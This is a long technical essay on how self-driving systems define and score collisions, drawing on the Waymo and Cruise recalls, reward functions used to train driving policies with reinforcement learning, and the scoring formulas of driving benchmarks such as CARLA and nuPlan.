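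This may help explain how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, a question the blog post raises. Waymo's cars must have passed a great many poles without hitting them, but passing a pole did not test its score if a mapped edge, the chosen path or a nearby object kept the car away. The recall covers software and maps going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for two years before the crash. To find it earlier, a tester would have had to inspect the scores directly or have a car pull over next to a pole with no mapped edge.

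### What the remedies changed

Waymo started updating the map on the day of the crash, and all its cars had the new version by 6 June. The update added hard road edges between the driveable surface and poles like this one. Waymo says the update was meant to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near such poles, which suggests that the company already had a rule for these places and that the alley map did not follow it.

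A mapped edge works even if the damage score is still wrong, but only where someone has drawn one. It would not help with a pole that a utility company put up the following week, so there the car depends on the software update that Waymo installed between 29 May and 3 June. Waymo says only that the update improves the system's "response" to poles and pole-like permanent objects.

Press reports were more specific. Wessling wrote that the update corrected the error that gave the pole a low score, and The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) made the same point in its headline. Waymo does not say this in the recall report, though it is a natural reading. A better response could also mean that the planner keeps its distance from tall, thin objects regardless of their score. In a statement to Gizmodo, Waymo mentioned only "a mapping and software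 issue".

### Gates and chains

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo eight days before the car hit the pole, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). The investigation covered 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. Some of the cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-1*, dated 23 May 2024, the agency added the pole crash to its list and asked Waymo to explain the "decision-making" that led to each incident.

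A second letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), defined the contacts it covered to include touching a stationary object or vehicle in a way that "could reasonably lead to" property damage or injury, even if it caused none. This definition is more useful to a planner than the one in the standing order, which requires actual or alleged harm. It still leaves out the plastic bag, but it covers a car that hits a gate and is undamaged.

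In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with such barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them, which involved chains or gates and happened between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo disclosed the other nine, which involved similar barriers and happened between February and December 2024. Waymo says it had identified the problem and was already working on software updates before NHTSA's investigation began. It released the version it treats as the remedy on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December, more than four months before the recall. Waymo says this version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no figure.

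Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. The sensors might not pick up a thin chain across a driveway in time, a failure that would have little in common with the pole collision. If the software detected a gate and the car drove on anyway, the case looks more like the one in Phoenix. A low damage score could explain it, but so could a wrong prediction that the gate would open. Waymo does not mention a damage score or a map error in the 2025 report, and its remedy changed only the software. In both recalls, cars drove into fixed objects that a person would have avoided, but the evidence does not establish that the collisions had the same cause.

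Waymo has sometimes been more explicit about how its software weighs hazards. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company explains that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A month earlier, Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane.

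NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action. It cited the pole and barrier recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. By then it had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

Even a perfect damage score would not be enough for gates and chains. A light chain might barely mark the car, so its score could correctly be low, but people stop for it because it means they should not enter. NHTSA's second letter treats gates and chains as traffic control devices, like signs, when they control traffic on private property that the cars can reach. Some hazards have nothing solid to score. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its fleet, by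 then 4,488 vehicles, in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

A separate rule against driving through gates would need exceptions, though. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, the car reversed through a gate arm to get clear, damaging the arm, and there was no report of a train hitting it. Whether software or a person chose to reverse, it was much better than staying on the tracks, where a hard constraint against touching gates would have kept the car.

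## Cruise in San Francisco: what kind of collision had occurred

In Waymo's pole and gate collisions, the software failed before impact, but the worst error by a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco came after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

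Cruise was a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, after redacting parts of Exponent's.

### From the green light to the final stop

Just before 9:30 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with the Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, both cars set off, and the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

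The times in the table are in seconds, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her. Most of the figures are Exponent's. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, read the first two speeds from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
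| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel problem and starts to stop the car | Slowing |
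| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, and "did not consider the potential of a collision" between them. Definitions of a crash that miss the cut-in also leave out collisions between other road users. Because the software didn't check for one here, the robotaxi had no warning that the Nissan might hit her. It kept its speed for about a second after the Nissan did, and then sped up slightly.

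Analysts dispute whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to request braking the instant she landed in its lane. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, a comparison that also came up after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in 2026. It adds that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems to conflict with its own figures, since the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment to brake in time. Koopman points out that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk or do whatever else is necessary for that person's safety.

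The second movement is less disputed. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software classified the impact

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a "Collision Detection Subsystem" that detected collisions and chose what the car did next. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The choice depended on characteristics such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This was already more than a yes-or-no flag. Exponent's account of the process comes down to four steps:

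1. Register a possible collision when the combined sensor data passes a threshold.
2. Sort whatever the car hit into "motor vehicle or large object" or "vulnerable road user or small object".
3. Place the impact at the front, rear, left or right of the car.
4. Estimate the severity, based on the likelihood of injury, and select a stopping manoeuvre.

The software registered the collision correctly. It had last recognised the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but this did not affect its response because it treated every unidentified object as a vulnerable road user.

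The software located an impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was on the ground close to the bumper, where the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software mistakenly recorded a side impact.

For this collision, the rule amounted to:

vulnerable road user AND front impact → emergency stop

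vulnerable road user AND side impact → pull over to the outermost lane

The side impact counted as less severe, so the software chose to pull over. Even then, the car should have stayed still, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid stopping place. As in Phoenix, the outcome required both a map error and a mistake about an object. With a correct map, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was, and Cruise might not have learned that its software could mistake a frontal impact for a side one.

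### A person under the car

The most important fact was that someone was under the car, but none of the inputs that Cruise and Exponent describe represents this. The location of the impact is at best a rough substitute. A person hit by the front bumper may well end up under the car, while a person who brushes against a door is more likely to end up beside it. But a cyclist who falls against the side can also end up under a rear wheel, and pulling over could then be the wrong response even though "side impact" would be the correct label.

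The car's left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move again until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it.

The car eventually stopped because of its fault-monitoring system. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the left front wheel spun. The wheel readings diverged until the software entered a "degraded state", which Cruise had designed for vehicle malfunctions. Three seconds later the car came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. Without the switch to that state, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over.

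### When clearing the lane is wrong

The robotaxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stopped or otherwise stable state an ADS must reach when it cannot continue its trip. After most contacts, clearing the lane is sensible. If another driver scrapes a robotaxi's door, leaving the robotaxi in traffic risks a second collision and may block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in the way at emergencies. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to such criticism, though the published investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

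Part of the problem is the definition of "minimal risk condition". California's regulations call it a "low-risk operating condition" for when the automation fails or a human does not take over as requested. The engineering body SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Neither definition mentions a person the car has already hit. If the only concern is avoiding another crash, stopping at the edge of the road counts as safer than stopping in a traffic lane, even if the car drags someone to get there.

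The toy cost function from earlier, which adds a penalty for contact to the seconds lost, has the same flaw. Once the car is resting on someone, every path, including staying still, carries the same contact penalty of 1,000, so the planner picks whichever loses the least time. Cruise did not use this formula, but any planner that only checks for contact will have this problem. Replacing the contact term with a damage score helps only if the score includes the further injury that moving would cause.

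Moving when it's unsafe is also a much worse mistake than staying put unnecessarily. A stopped car blocks a lane and runs some risk of a second collision, but a moving one can kill a person trapped underneath. When the software can't tell whether it's safe to move, it should usually wait.

In both papers, Koopman recommends waiting for a human to assess the scene before moving. The wait could have been short, because Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who could advise a car but not steer it, connected within five seconds of the impact. By then the robotaxi was already pulling over, having waited only 0.05 seconds after stopping.

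People at Cruise also misclassified the collision at first. One member of the remote team recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the incident staff, working from the remote team's information, initially recorded a "Sev-1", or minor collision. About two hours after the crash, they raised it to "Sev-0", a major collision with injury, which led Cruise to page up to 200 more employees.

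### Duties that begin at impact

Human drivers have new legal duties after a crash. San Francisco police cited the Nissan's driver, who fled, for failing to yield to the pedestrian. They also cited the driver under the section on injury accidents, which requires drivers to stop at the scene.

When a robotaxi with nobody in it injures someone, the company needs a way to find out where the injured person is, call for help and keep the car still until rescuers have finished. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they had to use the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car in place.

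California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also focused on what happened after the impact. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) withdrew permission for Cruise's commercial service on 24 October. On safety grounds, the DMV objected that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It did not cite the robotaxi's first impact with the woman as a reason. A companion order from the California DMV (2023) also stopped Cruise's driverless testing.

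A yes-or-no collision flag cannot make this distinction, because it has the same value during an impact that may have been hard to avoid and a dragging that the car could have avoided by doing nothing. A crash count cannot make it either, because the whole sequence is one crash.

A better specification would require the car to track anyone it may have hit. It could include a rule such as "after any contact that may involve a person, stay still until a human confirms that nobody is under or against the car". This rule needs exceptions, such as when the car is on a railway crossing with a train coming, and it depends on the confirmation being right. But it addresses the danger directly, while Cruise's software had to infer the danger from which side of the car the person had hit.

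### The recall and the end of the service

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems a week later. Cruise said that an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It did not say whether the update improved how the software located impacts, changed the response to side impacts or added a check for someone underneath. Locating the impact correctly would have been enough in this crash, but it would not help a cyclist who falls under a rear wheel after a side impact.

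Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". In the recall report, Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, fewer than one such collision would be expected over the roughly five million miles Cruise had driven, but about 3 to 27 would be expected over the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by mid-2026.

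The DMV also based the suspension on Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead.

The woman survived with severe injuries, and Koopman cites a press report of a settlement worth between $8 million and $12 million. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed driving with human supervision on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) for a later recall. That December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work. GM (2025) then took full ownership of Cruise and began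 moving its technology into Super Cruise, a driver assistance system for privately owned cars.

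## Reward functions that would accept a crash

Cruise's engineers had written a response for each kind of impact. In reinforcement learning, engineers instead write a rule for scoring the driving, and the software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in simulation. A crash lowers the score, and the size of the penalty determines how much risk of crashing is worth taking.

### Turning "drive well" into a sum

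A driving simulator runs in short steps, often a tenth of a second each. At each step the software observes the scene, chooses an action such as braking, and receives a reward. The rule that picks the actions is called the policy, and the sum of the rewards over a drive is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Most training also uses a discount factor, which makes a reward count slightly less for each step it is delayed.

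No simulator can measure good driving directly, so the designer picks things it can measure and adds them up with weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator:

reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed − 0.00002 × collision damage − 2 × overlap with the pavement − 2 × overlap with the wrong lane

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) takes damage in this formula to run from 0 to 1. On that reading, wrecking the car reduces the reward by 0.00002, while one metre of progress adds 1. The penalty for moving fully into the wrong lane is 100,000 times the penalty for the wreck. The formula discourages crashes a little more than these numbers suggest, because a collision also ends the drive and the car receives no further reward, but this has little effect close to the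 destination, where hardly any reward remains.

Many designers use a fixed penalty for any collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that this treats a minor bump at low speed like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some of the rewards they review vary the penalty with what the car hits, how much damage it does or how fast it is going. One formula sets the penalty at 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5), with speed in metres per second, so the penalty is 500 for contact at a standstill and 100,500 for contact at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Other rewards also penalise a short time to collision, so they penalise near misses too. Damage is hard to estimate outside a simulator, as it was with Waymo's utility pole.

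### A crash compared with a parked car

Knox and colleagues, who worked mainly at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They reconstructed the reward functions of 10 in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They could score only nine of these, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's simulator.

Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

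Under the CARLA formula, a one-kilometre trip with a crash in the middle returns 501 and staying parked returns 0. A reward function that Wang and colleagues published in 2020 also scores the trip higher than staying parked, but for a different reason. The trip returns only 175, but the parked car gets −3,711, mainly because it loses points at every step for not travelling at the desired speed.

One of the seven reward functions was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road safety standards. They also had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, but most of the gaps are too wide for these assumptions to matter much.

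All seven reward functions score a completed trip well above a crash (1,003 against 501 in the CARLA case), so a policy that can avoid a crash gains by doing so. The result therefore doesn't mean that software trained on these rewards will crash on purpose. The flaw matters when the car might not be able to avoid a crash. A person who expects to crash on an icy road stays at home, but these rewards give a higher return for setting off than for staying put, even when a crash halfway is certain.

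### How many kilometres per crash

The two rewards that passed could still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the indifference point is the value of p that solves:

return if parked = p × return if successful + (1 − p) × return if crashed halfway

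For every crash there are then p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 points per km, staying parked earns 0, and a crash carries a penalty of 100.

1. A successful trip returns 10 × 10 = 100.
2. A crash halfway returns 50 − 100 = −50.
3. Driving and parking are equal when 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so 150p = 50 and p = 1/3.
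4. That makes p/(1 − p) = 0.5, and the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per crash.

The penalty cancels everything the car could earn on a perfect trip, and still the reward is indifferent at one crash every 10 km. To see what a stricter standard would take, call the penalty C. A crash halfway now returns 50 − C, so p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100. Adding 0.5 gives C/100, and multiplying by 10 km gives C/10. The formula therefore reduces to:

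km per crash = penalty ÷ reward per km

For driving to score higher than parking only when there is less than one crash per million km, the crash penalty must be 10 million, or 100,000 times the value of a successful trip. If the penalty is below 50, driving scores higher than parking even when every trip ends in a crash.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of one police-reported crash per about 829,000 km for US drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. In the example, matching those rates would require penalties of about 8.3 million and 248,000.

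None of the nine published rewards came close. Of the two that ranked the parked car above the crash, one was indifferent at a crash every 0.11 km. The other, which used the speed-squared penalty, was the strictest of all at 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for it, apparently by mistake, since their result follows from about −2,342.)

They compared these figures with an estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human figures include only police-reported crashes, while a simulator registers every touch, but unreported scrapes cannot plausibly explain a factor of 2,000.

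The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research systems, so the finding says little about the robotaxis of the time.

### The learner that never moves

A penalty of 10 million causes a practical problem early in training, when the software crashes often. If it crashes once per kilometre, it loses about 10 million points for each kilometre it drives and none for staying parked. It soon learns to stand still, and then it never gets the driving experience it needs to improve.

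Knox and colleagues accept that a full collision penalty can teach the software not to drive at all, and point out that this is the right choice while it still drives badly. But they argue that the reward describes the task, which stays the same however badly the software drives, so they would change the training instead. The software can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the collision penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves.

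This answers the objection in principle by keeping the statement of what people want separate from the help a beginner needs. However, the paper does not report training a car this way and leaves a practical demonstration to future work.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the software learned to drive acceptably. A crash penalty chosen this way reflects what worked for training a particular system, which has no obvious connection to how many crashes the public would accept.

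### Shaping and missing attributes

Cars that are just starting to learn also struggle because the important rewards come late. A car that has to drive for several minutes before it receives any reward will rarely reach one by chance. Designers therefore add small rewards for behaviour that usually helps, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. These rewards encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, steer straight, overtake or avoid changing lanes.

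Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is weaving. Some shaping methods provably add rewards without changing which policies are best. But none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping explicitly separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Roach, an earlier system trained in CARLA, was rewarded for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Standing at a red light therefore earned points steadily with no risk of a collision. Some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached a green light. With a different training setup, the software got stuck not driving at all on many routes, because it earned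 high rewards for position and direction while standing still. So rewards, like a huge crash penalty, can evidently produce a car that never moves.

Another check is for missing attributes, which are outcomes that people care about but the reward leaves out. For driving, Knox and colleagues list attributes including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Most of these are hard to put on one scale. Breaking the law, for instance, can lead to a fine, a day in court or a prison sentence.

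Adding attributes can also count the same harm twice. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both include damage to the ego vehicle. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the ego vehicle, which requires the designer to decide whose damage counts.

They also suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of driving were worth a total of $1 to everyone concerned, a reward using that figure would be indifferent between driving and not driving at one death per 11.6 million km. Money makes the trade-off easier to see and argue about, but the reward still accepts some rate of deaths.

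### Collisions in newer reward functions

Researchers have since trained much better driving policies, many of them through self-play, in which copies of one policy control the traffic and learn from interacting with each other. Self-play exposes the policy to mistakes that careful human drivers seldom make. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts near the edge of the road. The policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while the one trained to imitate recorded driving runs off the road.

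Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used the Gigaflow simulator to train a policy over 1.6 billion km of self-play. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) adapted the method to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run a real car. CaRL learned to drive in the CARLA simulator without self-play. The table applies the parked-car comparison and the indifference formula to all three rewards. It uses the strictest collision weights, assumes a crash at 36 km/h, and ignores discounting and the smaller reward terms.

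| | Gigaflow | CaRL | Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress | 1 per goal, with one to four goals per trip | 100 for the whole route | 0.25 per waypoint, with up to eight per drive |
| Penalty for the crash | 4 | 1, and the drive ends | 2, and the drive ends |
| Does a parked car score higher than a crash halfway? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference point | One crash every one to four trips | None, as driving always scores higher | One crash every 0.4 km |
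| Traffic rules with a penalty | Red lights, driving against traffic | Red lights and speeding, among others | Red lights, driving against traffic |

The Tartu figure assumes waypoints 50 metres apart, which is the average spacing where the speed limit is 36 km/h.

Gigaflow represents every road user as a rectangle and registers a collision if the corners of one rectangle cross another between two time steps. It does not simulate what happens next, so there is no damage or injury to score. The penalty is a weight of up to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of the car's speed. At the highest weight, the penalty is about 3.1 for a touch at walking pace and 5 for a collision at 72 km/h. It does not depend on what the car hits, so it is the same for a pedestrian as for a lorry.

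The reward function also has no term for fault. A stationary car that someone else runs into still loses 3 points, while a car that cuts in and makes two others collide loses nothing. Penalizing the car for other drivers' mistakes may help in training, because it rewards defensive driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a driver that stays safe without anyone else's cooperation, and they made some simulated vehicles brake at random or fail to see others.

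They also gave each simulated driver a random collision weight between 0 and 3, which the policy receives as an input. Drivers with a weight near zero lose very little reward by crashing, so the other drivers practise against reckless traffic. To get a safe driver, they set the weight to 3.

Jaeger and colleagues made their reward deliberately simple. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed. A soft penalty, such as the one for speeding, multiplies that reward by a number below 1. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. They kept the subtraction small because a large penalty could make driving score worse than staying still early in training.

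A car that crashes therefore loses mostly the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. A crash halfway leaves it with 49 points instead of 100, while a crash in the last 1% of the route loses it at most 2 points. After the car arrives, a crash loses it only one point. This became a problem when Jaeger and colleagues moved to nuPlan, another simulator, where each run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes early. They added a small bonus for every frame the car survived, so that it would still be rewarded for avoiding collisions after reaching the end.

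### Small penalties and good drivers

These rewards are hardly better than the old ones by the standards of Knox and colleagues, but the policies trained with them drive better. The Gigaflow policy averaged more than 3 million simulated km between incidents when every car was set to drive cautiously. CaRL had about 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach.

This is probably because a good driver in these simulators gives up almost no reward by avoiding crashes. The car knows where nearby vehicles are, so it can reach its goals without hitting any of them, and a modest penalty is enough to make that the best option. The Tartu experiment supports this explanation. Sisask and colleagues varied the penalty for hitting the edge of the road between 0 and 1. Cars with very low penalties left the road more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no difference.

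Drivers with the lowest weights were the most likely to collide with other vehicles. Those with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of these collisions, although random pairing would put at least one of them in only about 19% of encounters.

A small penalty matters more when caution has a drawback, as it often does on a real road. Suppose a Gigaflow car has two goals left and could slow down for an unclear shape ahead, which would delay it by one second. Because of discounting, the delay would lower its reward by about 0.007 points, while a collision at 36 km/h would lower it by 4. The car therefore maximises its expected reward by driving on if the chance of a collision is below roughly 1 in 600. Most people would slow down even if the chance were much lower, if the shape might be a child.

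Cusumano-Towner and colleagues encountered this trade-off at traffic lights. Discounting reduces the value of later rewards, so when a red light is long, running it can score higher than waiting, even with the penalty. They left the reward unchanged and capped red lights at 10 seconds during training, so drivers with a high weight on the red-light penalty did not gain by running them. They report that the policy also waits at longer red lights in tests.

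### Rules without a reward

Neither self-play reward penalises a car for failing to give way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a penalty for running stop signs in their main text, but their formula covers only red lights. Sisask and colleagues left out stop lines because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, and they did not want the car to stop at every yield sign.

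The researchers then tested which rules the Tartu policy had learned anyway. In 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the software, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The cars had learned to negotiate, but there is no evidence that they used the stop lines to do so.

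At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped the car for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. A reward based on contact gives a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian the same score as one that stops.

Even the red-light rule had a gap, because the simulator drew each stop line only across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars only for crossing that line. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, a car broke the rule if it touched the line while the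 light was red. CARLA also penalised cars that had already crossed the line but were not fully inside the junction when the light turned red.

Sisask and colleagues suggest penalties for running a red light and for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Giving way is harder to specify, and they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Each penalty also needs a weight, so someone has to decide how large the penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian should be relative to the reward for reaching a waypoint. Some researchers avoid this by ranking the rules instead of weighting them.

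Another approach is to use human driving to make up for what the reward omits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for driving that a model of human behaviour finds likely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of recorded driving cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8% for a policy trained on 100 maps. More data did not help further, and the rate with three hours was 21.8%. A greater variety of roads had a larger effect. A policy trained on 50,000 maps with no human data had an at-fault rate of 3.8%. Its rate for all collisions was 7.6%, so counting only at-fault collisions leaves out about half of them.

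Developers can also check the planner's output instead of relying on the reward alone. PlusAI (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, trains its planner through self-play. Like Waymo, it uses a separate layer to check the proposed trajectories for collisions. A low crash penalty in training then matters less, as long as the check uses a better definition of a collision than the reward did.

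## How driving benchmarks score a collision

A benchmark is a fixed set of driving situations with a formula for scoring how well software handles them. Researchers use benchmarks to rank trained driving software, regardless of the reward used in training. Three of the best known are the CARLA Leaderboard, nuPlan and NAVSIM. Each combines collisions with several other factors into a single score.

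### Overlapping boxes

Simulators usually detect collisions as Gigaflow does, by treating road users as rectangles. In nuPlan (2023), a collision occurs when the ego vehicle's rectangle, or bounding box, intersects another one. An overlap that lasts for several frames counts as one collision. nuPlan then excludes the other object from later measurements, so if a car hit a pedestrian and then dragged them, as Cruise's robotaxi did, nuPlan would not record the dragging.

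Checking for overlap is quick and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't distinguish a collision at walking pace from one at 80 km/h. Simulators have the data to do so. nuPlan calculates the energy of each at-fault collision but leaves it out of the score. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the manual for a commercial testing tool, describes a function that grades collisions from S0 to S3. The grade depends on the change in speed when two vehicles collide, and on the vehicle's speed when it hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

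The box test also doesn't detect near misses, so nuPlan adds a separate check on time to collision. At each moment, the check projects every road user forward in a straight line at constant speed, and the car fails if a collision is less than 0.95 seconds away. This catches a car that brakes very late behind a queue, but not one that passes 10 cm from a cyclist at 50 km/h, because their paths are parallel and never meet.

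These scores also exclude collisions between other road users. In many simulations, the other vehicles replay movements recorded from real traffic, so they can't swerve into each other when the ego vehicle cuts in. Even when they can react, the score counts only collisions involving the ego vehicle's bounding box.

### CARLA's multipliers

In the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, driving software follows set routes through simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* gives the original formula:

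driving score = percentage of route completed × infraction penalty

The infraction penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a set factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

Suppose several cars finish the route. One that hits a wall scores 65, while one that misses two stop signs scores 100 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 64. One that hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that runs two red lights scores 49. The penalties rank single infractions sensibly, but few people would consider running two red lights on an empty street worse than hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route also gets the same score as one that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops.

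Because the penalties are multiplied, a vehicle also loses fewer points for each further collision. It loses 50 points for hitting the first pedestrian, 25 for the second and 12.5 for the third. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept the formula and added penalties for driving too slowly, getting stuck in a scenario and failing to yield to emergency vehicles.

### Stopping early to score more

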